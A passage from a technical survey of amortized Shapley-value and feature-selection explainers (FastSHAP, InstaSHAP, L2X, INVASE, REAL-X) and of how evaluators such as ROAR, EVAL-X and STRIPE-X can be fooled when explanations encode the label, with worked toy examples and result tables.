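The special loss turned out to be unnecessary. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an explainer by ordinary regression on quick, inaccurate estimates of the Shapley values. In the toy example, adding the features in a single random order gives one such estimate. If x1 comes first, the credits are 0.3 for x1 and 0.2 for x2. If x2 comes first, they are 0 and 0.5. Neither pair is right, but a network trained on both with squared error learns their average, 0.15 and 0.35. A surrogate learns 0.8 from targets of 0 and 1 for the same reason.

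The noise in the estimates has to average out to zero, because the explainer learns any bias, while random error only slows down training. In the experiments, explainers worked well when trained on estimates from random orders or from KernelSHAP, whose bias shrinks as the sample grows, but did poorly when trained on estimates from SGD-Shapley, which has a known bias.

For ImageNette, Covert and colleagues trained the explainer on labels computed from as few as 512 sampled subsets per image. Its output was much closer than its training labels to the reference values, which came from KernelSHAP with a million samples. It was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although the labels had used about a tenth as many. For the same total computation, the explainer was more accurate than separate KernelSHAP runs on datasets of 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with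 dataset size.

Covert and colleagues also point to a possible weakness of FastSHAP's loss. Its curvature, 1/H_{d−1}, shrinks as the number of features d grows, which makes the loss a weaker indicator of the error. But the harmonic number H_{d−1} grows very slowly, from about 5.9 for 196 features to about 12 for 100,000. When they compared FastSHAP directly with their newer method, the two were about equally accurate for the same amount of computation. The newer method's main advantage is simplicity, since it works with any unbiased estimator and also applies to other scores, such as the value of each training example.

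Stochastic amortization works with any method of computing v(S), such as setting hidden features to their averages, so it does not require a mask-trained model. With conditional removal, however, computing each v(S) still takes a lot of computation, and using a surrogate is still the way to reduce it most.

### InstaSHAP

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, replace the separate explainer with a model that contains its own Shapley values. They use a generalized additive model, which adds up terms that each depend on one feature or a small group of features. For two features it has the form

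F(x) = f_0 + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + f_12(x1, x2).

During training, the estimators draw masks from the Shapley kernel and include a term only if all its features are visible. They fit the sum of the included terms to a surrogate model's estimate of v(S). This forces each term to represent what its group of features adds beyond the smaller groups within it. A feature's Shapley value is then its own term plus a share of the term for each group it belongs to, split equally among the group's features.

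For the toy input (1,1), the constant is 0.5 and the three terms are 0.3, 0.5 and −0.3. Splitting the group term, −0.3, equally between the two features gives 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 for x1 and 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 for x2. The group term is negative because the features share some information, so their separate contributions add up to too much. Enouen and Liu call this redundancy, and distinguish it from synergy, where two features together reveal more than the sum of their parts. A Shapley value combines both effects into one number, so you can't tell from the 0.15 alone that x1 adds 0.3 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second.

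On simulated data with ten features in correlated pairs, InstaSHAP learned the exact Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP. The simulation suited InstaSHAP because the correct answer had only a few low-order terms. FastSHAP's explainer is more flexible, since each score can depend on the whole input, but it has more to learn.

InstaSHAP trains its additive model on random masks, using targets from a surrogate that was also trained on random masks. It therefore inherits the surrogate's errors, as FastSHAP does.

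Enouen and Liu also propose a test of whether to trust Shapley values on a given dataset: train an additive model with single-feature terms only, and see whether it matches the accuracy of the original. These are some of their results:

| Task | Measure | Original network | Single-feature terms | With group terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly demand for rental bikes | error (lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
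| Type of tree on a plot of land | accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Species of bird in a photograph | accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For bike rentals, the important group is the hour and whether it is a working day, since people ride at different times on weekends. For trees, it is altitude and soil, which overlap because some soils occur only at certain altitudes. A few dozen group terms were enough to match the network on both tables. For birds, even terms covering blocks of 3 × 3 patches fell far short of matching it. The network probably depends on larger or more distant combinations, although a better additive design might close some of the gap.

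Passing the test proves less than Enouen and Liu suggest, though failing it is a good reason for caution. The toy model f(x) = x2 passes perfectly because it is already a single-feature term, yet its conditional Shapley values still contain the hidden group term of −0.3, which comes from the dependence between the features. Enouen and Liu's own theorems allow for such cases, in which features are correlated and a model that single-feature terms can represent exactly still has group terms under conditional removal.

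The gap for birds does not measure an error in the Shapley values either. Enouen and Liu say that using SHAP amounts to throwing away at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. But in their additive model the term for a patch depends only on that patch, whereas its Shapley value can depend on the whole photograph. The Shapley values for each photograph still add up to the change in the prediction, but they don't show which patches worked together.

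## What goes wrong when the choice of features depends on the input?

FastSHAP, ViT Shapley and InstaSHAP all train on masks that are independent of the input. In other methods, a selector network uses the input to choose which features a predictor network receives. If the two networks train together, the predictor can learn something quite different from the conditional expectation.

Suppose that a selector for the toy model shows x1 whenever x2 = 1, and shows nothing whenever x2 = 0. The predictor then receives three kinds of input:

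| Visible | Share of cases | Target | Learned prediction | Conditional expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 = 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| x1 = 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The predictor is always right, although it never receives x2. It does not need the value of x1 either, because the presence of x1 reveals that x2 = 1. This is called encoding, where the choice of features passes on information about the label that their values do not contain. A user who saw the perfect accuracy might conclude that x1 fully explains the output, but a guess based on the value of x1 alone would be right only 80% of the time.

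### The exact condition

The proof for random masks assumed that the mask is independent of the data. This is sufficient, but a weaker condition will do. Without independence, the best prediction under squared error is E[Y | x_S, M = S]. Let B be 1 if the mask shows exactly S and 0 otherwise. Then

E[Y | x_S, M = S] − E[Y | x_S] = Cov(Y, B | x_S) / P(B = 1 | x_S).

The covariance measures whether Y tends to be higher when the mask shows S, among cases with the same visible values. In the toy example with x1 = 1 visible, Y and B both equal x2, so their covariance is the variance of x2, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by 0.8, the probability that the mask shows S, gives 0.2, which is the gap between 1 and 0.8.

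The predictor therefore learns the conditional expectation if and only if this covariance is zero for every subset and every set of visible values that occurs in training. Once we know the visible values, also knowing the mask must not change the expected output. For a classifier, the mask must not change any part of the label distribution, so p(y | x_S, M = S) = p(y | x_S). For a surrogate, f(X) replaces Y in these conditions.

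Some masks depend on the data and still meet the condition. Suppose the selector always shows x1, and adds x2 only if x1 = 1. The mask depends on x1, but x1 is always visible. When x1 = 0 appears alone, the predictor learns 0.2, which is correct. Medical records have similar gaps when a doctor uses the first test result to decide whether to order a second test, provided the first result is in the record. A mask may also depend on a hidden feature that is unrelated to the output, such as a randomly assigned record number.

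Even harmless dependence can leave some inputs out of training. In this example, x1 = 1 never appears alone, so the predictor's output for that input could be anything.

### How L2X and INVASE train their networks

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X to explain existing models. The user chooses a number k, and for each input L2X looks for the k features that share the most information with the model's output. The selector scores every feature using the complete input, and the program draws k features according to the scores. The predictor receives the values of those features, with zeros everywhere else, and learns to reproduce the model's output. Training adjusts both networks to lower the same loss.

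A feature is either included or left out, so the program normally couldn't calculate how a small change in a score affects the loss. During training, L2X therefore multiplies each feature by a number that is usually close to 0 or 1 but can vary smoothly in between.

Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of features vary from one input to the next. Their selector gives each feature a probability of being shown, and the loss includes a penalty for every feature shown. A third network predicts from the full input and serves as a reference, which makes the selector's training less noisy without changing the best solution. Apart from L2X's fixed k, both methods maximise

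E[log q(Y | X_S, M) − λ|S|],

where q is the predictor's probability for the correct output and λ is the penalty per feature.

Chen and colleagues justified their version with a bound that holds for a subset fixed in advance but fails if the subset depends on the whole input. For a fixed subset, no predictor can achieve a higher average log-probability than the true p(y | x_S), so raising the predictor's score should bring it closer to that distribution. With the toy selector's masks, however, the true conditional probabilities have an average cross-entropy of 0.60, while the jointly trained predictor reaches 0, because joint training rewards it for using the information in the visible values and the mask together.

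### A single feature can carry the label

Jethani and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the joint objective favours encoding. Their first lemma assumes that the features determine the label without noise and that there are at least as many features as classes. Under these assumptions, if the penalty grows with the number of features shown, the best selector shows at most one feature for any input.

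The proof uses the fact that D features give D + 1 masks that show at most one feature. The selector can classify the input itself and use a different mask for each of up to D + 1 classes. The predictor can then make perfect predictions by learning which mask stands for which class, and showing more features would only add to the penalty. Jethani's *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X* gives the example of a selector that shows a pixel on the left of the image for a dog and a pixel on the right for a cat.

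The argument extends to noisy labels, where the selector has to transmit class probabilities instead of a single class. A 784-pixel image has 307,721 masks that show at most two pixels, so the selector can transmit any of 307,721 different forecasts through its choice of mask.

### Features that decide which others matter

The second lemma concerns data in which one feature, which Jethani and colleagues call a control flow feature, determines which of the others affect the label. In their example, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If a patient's troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart may be the most informative. If it is normal, the cause may be outside the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin matters for every patient, but the lemma shows that the best joint solution leaves it out.

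The proof compares two selectors, one that gives the predictor troponin and the relevant images, and another that gives it only the images. If each branch uses a different set of features, the type of image reveals whether troponin was abnormal. Both selectors therefore allow equally good predictions, but the one that omits troponin has a smaller penalty.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) proved in *Hide&Seek* that this can happen even if the branches use the same features. Suppose ice cream sells only on days of 25°C or more. The selector can hide the temperature on all warm days, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means warm. In general, if the output depends only on which of several ranges a feature falls in, the selector can hide the feature throughout the most common range without losing accuracy. If only the feature's sign matters, and it is negative half of the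 time, the selector then leaves it out of at least half of the explanations. The theorem shows that such a solution exists and beats the intended one, but training may not find it.

### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X, which keeps the selector but trains the predictor separately:

1. Show or hide each feature on the flip of a fair coin, and train the predictor on the result.
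2. Let the selector choose features for the same inputs, and run the predictor on them.
3. Adjust only the selector, to improve the prediction and reduce the number of features shown.

The program can alternate between these steps or finish training the predictor first, and the two versions gave similar results. Since the selector's masks never affect the predictor's training, the predictor cannot learn a code from them.

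Suppose the predictor for the toy example is perfect. For the input (1,1), the selector's loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69 if it shows nothing, −log 0.8 + λ = 0.22 + λ if it shows x1, and λ if it shows x2. If λ is below 0.69, the loss is lowest when the selector shows x2, both for this input and for the other three.

EVAL-X applies the same idea to scoring. It is an evaluator trained on the true labels with coin-flip masks and plays no part in producing the explanations. To score a method, one gives EVAL-X the features the method selected and measures how well it predicts the label. The toy selector that encodes x2 would score 65%, because EVAL-X would be right for x1 = 1, wrong for x1 = 0, and would have to guess in the half of cases with nothing visible.

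An earlier scoring method, ROAR, retrains a model on the selected features. In the toy example, that model would learn the code and be right every time. EVAL-X avoids this, though later researchers have questioned how reliable its scores are.

### Tests on simulated data

The researchers compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and a control method, BASE-X, which trains both networks together but otherwise copies REAL-X's optimisation. They used three simulated datasets that earlier papers on L2X and INVASE had used. Each has 11 independent features, and the sign of x11 determines which of two formulas generates the label. In dataset 1, for example, the label depends on x1 and x2 if x11 is negative and on x3 to x6 otherwise. The table shows how often each method selected x11, which is always important, and how accurately EVAL-X predicted the label from the selected features.

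| Method | x11 selected, dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | EVAL-X accuracy, dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68.6% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| L2X | 24.3% | 31.2% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 70.1% | 76.9% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 47.2% | 37.6% | 66.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| BASE-X | 35.0% | 24.5% | 27.2% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 78.7% |

The lemma predicts that the joint methods would never select x11. They did select it sometimes, but far too rarely. Jethani and colleagues attribute these selections to incomplete training in INVASE, and in L2X to a k large enough to leave room for x11 without extra penalty.

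The problem would be hard to see from the accuracy columns. On dataset 1, L2X left out x11 three quarters of the time and still scored within 0.2 percentage points of REAL-X. Its accuracy was even slightly higher under EVAL-X than with its own predictor (67.1%). A missing control flow feature is easy to detect here only because the researchers knew which features generated the labels.

On dataset 1, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE and BASE-X. Jethani and colleagues link this to the requirement that REAL-X's predictor work on random subsets.

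Ellinson and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 runs per dataset. REAL-X again always found x11, while INVASE found it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. When they added x11 to INVASE's selections by hand, the share of important features found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%. INVASE's failure was therefore almost entirely that it missed x11, as the theory predicts.

### Handwritten digits and chest X-rays

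For MNIST, Jethani and colleagues chose the settings that showed the fewest pixels while keeping each method's accuracy within 5% of the accuracy of a model that used the whole image (97.8%).

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image, but EVAL-X, given the same pixels, did little better than guessing among ten digits. L2X's selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, which the predictor used to classify the image. BASE-X also showed signs of encoding, since it selected few or no pixels for 1s and 7s. INVASE chose much the same pixels for every digit, which the researchers attributed to poor optimisation.

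The evaluator's errors may have contributed to these gaps. When a fair coin decides whether to include each of 784 pixels, a subset of just one pixel almost never occurs, so EVAL-X had effectively no training on inputs like L2X's. This hardly matters for L2X, because the brightness of one pixel could not plausibly identify a digit 96% of the time, but it makes the scores of 50.3% and 56.9% harder to interpret. REAL-X may also have an advantage in this test, since its selector was trained to choose features that work well for a predictor trained in the same way as EVAL-X.

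The third test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. Doctors diagnose this condition by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest, so a good explanation should show the edges of both. The selectors chose blocks of pixels, and a model that used the whole image was right 78.0% of the time. The researchers then asked two radiologists to look at 50 test images, each with the four methods' selections in random order. The radiologists ranked the selections by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis, with 1 as the best rank and ties allowed. Jethani and colleagues report these results:

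| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% | 1.08 |
| L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% | 2.29 |

With only 300 test images, the three joint methods' EVAL-X scores cannot be distinguished from chance or from one another, but REAL-X's lead is much too large to be chance. The radiologists also strongly favoured REAL-X, and their judgement is useful because it does not depend on a mask-trained model. However, there were only two of them, and they judged whether a doctor could use the selected regions. A network might use those regions differently.

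### The cost of separate training

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but the predictor has to work for every subset the selector might try. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is difficult if hidden values are replaced by a constant, because the ideal predictor can then change abruptly from one input to the next. If the predictor is wrong about some subsets, those errors may distort which features the selector chooses.

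One test used images that place a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing, in random order. The label depends only on the digit, so any pixel selected from the clothing is a mistake. When the selector showed about 10% of the pixels, filling the hidden pixels with several plausible sets of values and averaging the predictions led to fewer such mistakes than REAL-X's method. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, however, filling the hidden pixels with plausible values did about as well as filling them with constants.

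The choice of constant also mattered. Jethani and colleagues recommend a value that does not occur in the data, although they used zero in their experiments. On simulated dataset 3, Senetaire and colleagues tried constants from −10 to 9, and both joint and separate training did much worse when the constant was below −1 or above 1. Richman and Wüthrich also had trouble with a remote value.

Ellinson and colleagues kept joint training but changed what the predictor receives. Their method, Hide&Seek, mixes each feature with a random value from the same column of the data, in proportions that the selector sets. The predictor receives no mask, and no constant that would reveal which features were hidden. In the simulations with a switch like x11, the method typically found the switch in every case. When all the features were strongly correlated, it still found the switch more than 99.4% of the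 time on average. It trained and explained 10,000 cases in about five seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X.

Another test used credit card records with strongly correlated features and simulated labels. When the labels depended on a switch, Hide&Seek found between 87% and 96% of the important features, and REAL-X found between 48% and 79%. This test counts a correlated substitute as a mistake, even if it is almost as informative as the feature it replaces.

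Ellinson and colleagues say that encoding would be impossible in theory if the replacement values came from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones, because the completed inputs would look exactly like real data. That is true for a subset fixed in advance, but not if the selector's choice depends on the hidden values. If the toy selector shows x1 only when x2 = 1, then x1 equals 1 in 80% of cases when it is visible and 50% when the program redraws it. Overall, x1 equals 1 in 65% of the completed inputs but 50% of the real ones, so the choice of mask still changes the distribution of the completed inputs.

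## Can a mask-trained model be trusted to score explanations?

Researchers can rarely compare an explanation with a correct answer. For example, a neural network can predict diabetes from an electrocardiogram, but doctors do not yet know which parts of the signal indicate the disease. Researchers can instead use an evaluator to test how well an explanation's top-ranked features predict the label.

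In *Don't be fooled* (2023), Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath use a version of the inclusion test from the FastSHAP experiments. They raise n, the percentage of top-ranked features shown, from 0 to 100 and plot the average log-probability that the evaluator gives to the true label. The plot is an inclusion curve, and the area under it is

iAUC = E[log g(Y | x_top n%)],

where g is the evaluator's prediction and the average runs over the test cases and over n. A higher value is better.

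Suppose the label in the toy data equals x2. The average log-probability is log 0.5 = −0.69 with nothing visible and 0 with both features visible. With one feature visible, it is 0 if the ranking puts x2 first and −0.50 if it puts x1 first. Averaged over these three points, the x2-first ranking scores −0.23 and the x1-first ranking scores −0.40.

The best ranking overall may not be the best at every step. If x1 and x2 predict the label perfectly together but poorly alone, and x3 alone predicts it almost perfectly, then x3 is the best single feature and x1 and x2 are the best pair. A ranking that starts with x3 therefore can't have the best pair as its first two features.

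### Blanking and retraining

The simplest alternative to an evaluator is to blank out features of the original model's input and record how its output changes. The altered inputs are out-of-distribution, and a developer can exploit this. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited it on two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Sufficiency is the model's confidence in its prediction given only the selected words, minus its confidence given the whole text. Comprehensiveness is its confidence given the whole text, minus its confidence without the selected words.

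Hsia and colleagues trained a second network to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the selected words or lacked them. A wrapper around the classifier kept its output for complete texts, but returned full confidence when given only the selected words and none when given the rest. On movie reviews, the sum of the two scores, which cannot exceed 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.80 for explanations based on the model's attention weights. For words picked at random, it rose from −0.05 to 0.77, above the 0.37 that LIME achieved without the wrapper. The wrapper did not change the explanations or the predictions for real reviews.

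ROAR, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining. It deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test input, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far accuracy falls. A companion test keeps only the top-ranked features. In both, the new model can learn from the pattern of gaps as well as from the visible values. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the two sources with an identity from information theory:

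I(X′; C) = I(X′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | X′),

where X′ is the altered image, C its class and M the mask. The left side is what the retrained model can use. I(X′; C | M) is the information in the visible values, which the test is meant to measure, and I(C; M) is the information in the mask. The subtracted term is whatever the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the altered image. If the hidden pixels are plainly black, anyone can read the mask off the image, so that term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

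This is why the toy selector that encodes x2 gets a perfect score in the companion test. In the deletion test, a leak instead makes the explanation look worse than it is, because the new model stays accurate.

The same paper proposes ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy estimates of the missing pixels so that the mask is hard to detect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still reports ROAD scores, because the usual insertion and deletion tests can leak information through the shape of the removed area. But ROAD doesn't address redundancy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) repeats a caveat from ROAR's inventors that a retrained model may stay accurate either because the deleted features were meaningless or because the remaining ones carry the same information.

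An evaluator trained on random masks cannot learn how a method encodes the label in its choice of features. The same evaluator can also score every method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each. However, like a surrogate, the evaluator is not the model that the user wants to understand. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) makes the same objection to ROAR's retrained models.

Two later methods narrow that gap. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a copy of the original model on inputs with a fixed share of features randomly removed, and removes at most that share during scoring. If fine-tuning removed 10% of 200 features and an explanation selects 40, scoring removes a random 20 of those 40.

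*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) instead adds masking to the fine-tuning of the language model itself, so the model being explained can also score the explanations. Masks based on an explanation differ from random ones, so the paper tests whether the resulting texts are still in-distribution for the model. They passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning, except on a few datasets when every word was hidden. A pass means only that the test found no sign of out-of-distribution inputs, and the test does not check for encoding.

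### Explanations for a known class

An explanation can leak the label even if the evaluator is perfect. SHAP, LIME and GradCAM score features for one class at a time. When a researcher requests scores for the true class, features that make that class more likely rank highest and those that make it less likely rank lowest.

Suppose that the label in the toy data is 1 with probability (x1 + x2) / 2, so it matches the features when they agree and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when they differ. Given only x1 = 1, a perfect evaluator assigns label 1 a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Given only x2 = 0, it assigns label 1 a probability of 0.1. For the input (1,0), the Shapley values for class 1 are therefore 0.4 for x1 and −0.4 for x2, and the signs are reversed for class 0. The top feature is x1 if the label is 1 and x2 if the label is 0. In both cases, the evaluator gives the true label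 a probability of 0.9 when it sees only the top feature, although the label's probability given both features is 0.5.

Over all inputs, the top feature alone scores log 0.9 = −0.11, which beats the −0.14 for both features together. This would be impossible if the ranking depended only on the input. For any x, the true distribution p(y | x) has the highest average log-probability, so a prediction from fewer features can at best equal it. Jethani and colleagues prove both results. In their medical example, a discharge note might imply a 55% chance that the patient returns to hospital, but without the word "denies" in "denies chest pain", the chance could appear to be 80%.

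Using the predicted class removes this leak on average, because the prediction depends only on the input, but it can still mislead about a single case. If a model breaks the tie at (1,0) in favour of class 1, the explanation shows x1 and makes class 1 look 90% likely when its probability is 50%.

Jethani and colleagues' alternative takes every class into account. They set

v(S) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S)),

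so a subset has a high value if its prediction is close to the prediction from the full input. They show that the ranking with the highest iAUC minimises this divergence, averaged over all values of n. SHAP-KL estimates the Shapley values of v, and FastSHAP-KL trains an amortized explainer to output them. Neither optimises iAUC directly. At (1,0) in the toy example, v is 0 with nothing or everything visible and −0.51 with either feature alone, so both features get a score of 0. This avoids false confidence, but it also hides the fact that each feature is strong evidence and that the two cancel out.

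They tested ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. In every dataset, many of the seven class-specific methods scored higher with some of the features than with all of them when explaining the true class. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly did not, though each slightly exceeded the full-input score on one dataset. That could not happen with a perfect evaluator, so the excess gives a rough idea of the evaluator's error. The class-specific methods exceeded the full-input score by more, which suggests that leakage caused most of their excess.

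The table shows some of the iAUC scores when the class-specific methods explained the predicted class. SHAP-S is SHAP with a surrogate.

| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
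| GradCAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |

SHAP-KL is best compared with SHAP-S, and FastSHAP-KL with FastSHAP, because each pair differs mainly in the value function. The KL versions did better on the recordings and photographs and slightly worse on the notes. REAL-X, which also considers the whole distribution, did best on the recordings and near the bottom on the photographs, and it failed to train on the notes. The case against explaining the true class is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular replacement. Class-specific scores also remain useful when the class being explained is the same for every input, as when chemists want to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to kill bacteria.

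### Words chosen to fit the prediction

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to detect encoding. Hsia and colleagues tested whether it does, using movie reviews and an explanation method that deliberately used nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. They counted how often each word appeared in positive and in negative training reviews. For each new review, they selected the words most typical of the class the classifier predicted.

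| Words selected | EVAL-X accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues counted a method as caught if its accuracy under EVAL-X was more than 10% below that, so ten words were enough to avoid being caught. The margin was comfortable at 50 words but thin at ten, because the score varied by about five percentage points between evaluators trained from different random seeds.

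A more accurate evaluator would not solve the problem. EVAL-X estimates p(Y | x_S), the share of positive reviews among all reviews that contain the visible words. Most reviews that contain "terrible" are negative, so a correct evaluator should predict a negative label from that word. But the selector read the whole review, predicted a negative label, and then chose a word to match. In a review that begins "My day was terrible", the word may have nothing to do with the movie. The evaluator's estimate covers all reviews that contain "terrible", so it cannot account for the fact that the selector would have shown a different word if it had predicted a positive label.

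The choice of score also matters. In the toy example, the label is 1 with probability (x1 + x2) / 2, and the classifier predicts 1 whenever the features differ. If a selector always shows a feature equal to the predicted label, the evaluator's accuracy is 90%, the same as with both features visible. But its average log-probability falls from −0.14 to −0.33, because it is now 90% confident even when the label is a coin toss. Hsia and colleagues used the same measures as the original EVAL-X experiments, accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well the evaluator ranks positive cases above negative ones. Neither directly penalises this overconfidence.

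Their other attack would defeat any measure of accuracy. Someone with access to the evaluator can try words one by one until one produces the desired prediction. To attack without access, they trained four imitation evaluators and chose the words by combining their votes. This gave an accuracy of 80.0% with ten words and 91.0% with 100.

Hsia and colleagues conclude that the EVAL-X metrics are unsuitable as a benchmark, which is right when developers compete to optimise the score. The word lists Hsia and colleagues use still have some value, since words typical of negative reviews are evidence of a negative review. The lists do not explain how the classifier reached its prediction, but an evaluator trained on true labels does not measure that.

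### A definition of encoding

Hsia and colleagues called an explanation encoded if its author used only the predicted label, so their definition depends on how the explanation was made. The definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) depends only on the explanations and the data. Let B_S be 1 if a method selects exactly the features in S and 0 otherwise. The method encodes if, for some share of the explanations it produces, Y and B_S are dependent given x_S. This is the same condition under which a jointly trained predictor departs from p(y | x_S), but the definition applies to explanations from any source.

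An explanation method encodes information about the label in its choice of features only if the visible values leave that choice uncertain and knowing the choice as well changes the probability of the label. Methods that always show the same feature or choose features by coin flip do not encode, even if their explanations are useless. When a method does not encode, the visible values contain everything the explanation reveals about the label.

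*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect in text classifiers whose selector and predictor are trained together. The selector can create a correlation between a piece of text and the label even if the two are unrelated in the original data.

Puli and colleagues test existing scores on an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An explanation that shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 encodes, because the choice of coin reveals c. When a = 1 is visible, the probability of label 1 is 0.9 if we know that c = 1, but only 0.7 if we don't know c.

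ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score. When c = 1, deleting a leaves b and c, which carry no information about the label. When c = 0, deleting b leaves a and c, which are equally uninformative. A retrained model can only guess, so the explanation appears to have found everything important. FRESH, which cuts the selected features out instead of masking them, fails in the same way.

EVAL-X does better because its best possible score rules out encoding, provided that the score is the log-probability. That score falls short of the maximum by the average divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | x_S), which is zero only if the visible values predict the label as well as the full input does. In that case, the choice of which features to show adds no information about the label. With accuracy or AUROC, Puli and colleagues found that several encoding explanations tied with the best.

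But users usually want short explanations, and a limit on length can put the maximum out of reach. In the coin example, the exact scores are:

| Features shown | Encodes | EVAL-X | Encoding penalty before weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | no | −0.33 | 0 |
| whichever of a and b matters | yes | −0.44 | 0.10 |
| always a | no | −0.61 | 0 |
| always c | no | −0.69 | 0 |

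If the explanation may show only one feature, the encoding one wins.

### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α E[I(B_S; Y | x_S)].

The mutual information measures how much the selection reveals about the label beyond the visible values. It is zero if and only if the explanation does not encode. The weight α sets the size of the penalty.

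An explanation that does not encode receives no penalty, so its score is at least −H(Y), the score for guessing without any features. For two equally common classes, −H(Y) is −0.69. No explanation based only on the input can score above −H(Y | X) on EVAL-X. These limits differ by I(X; Y), so a penalty larger than I(X; Y) puts an encoding explanation below every non-encoding one. In the coin example, α = 0.37 / 0.10, or about 3.6, is enough.

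An explanation that encodes only slightly has a small mutual information and needs a larger weight α, so no fixed value is sure to catch every case. Puli and colleagues used 20 throughout, which separated the known cases in their tests but also multiplies any error in estimating the penalty by 20.

Estimating how much the selection and the label are related takes another network, which predicts the selection from the visible values with and without the label so that the two predictions can be compared. This network has to be fitted again for each explanation method, which EVAL-X was designed to avoid. A generative model could replace the network.

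The images used to test the scores each contain two coloured patches and two animal photographs. If the top-left patch is blue, the label depends on whether the upper photograph shows a dog, and if it is red, the label depends on the lower photograph. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Patches shown | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| colour and the relevant photograph | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
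| always the lower photograph | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| relevant photograph only | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| patch whose prediction best matches the full one | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| one of two colour patches, as a code for the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X detected the crude position code in the last row, but it gave the other two encoding explanations better scores than the fixed photograph. STRIPE-X scored all three encoding explanations below −0.69.

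The right order depends on what the user needs. The relevant photograph does not show the role of colour, but it gives the user more information about the label than a photograph that is irrelevant half of the time. STRIPE-X would rank even a patch of noise above the relevant photograph, so it is better suited to flagging encoding than to choosing the most useful explanation.

REAL-X also failed this test. When Puli and colleagues restricted it to one patch, it chose the relevant photograph for every image and never the colour. In simulations with a limit of one feature, it left out the switch for at least 80% of inputs. Training the predictor separately stops it from learning a code, but the selector can still use a feature that it then leaves out. Ellinson and colleagues nevertheless wrote in August 2026 that REAL-X avoids information leakage.

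This is consistent with the earlier result that REAL-X always found x11, because there it could show several features, with a penalty for each one. In the coin example, adding c improves the expected log-probability by about 0.12, so a selector with a perfect predictor would show c only if the penalty per feature were below that amount.

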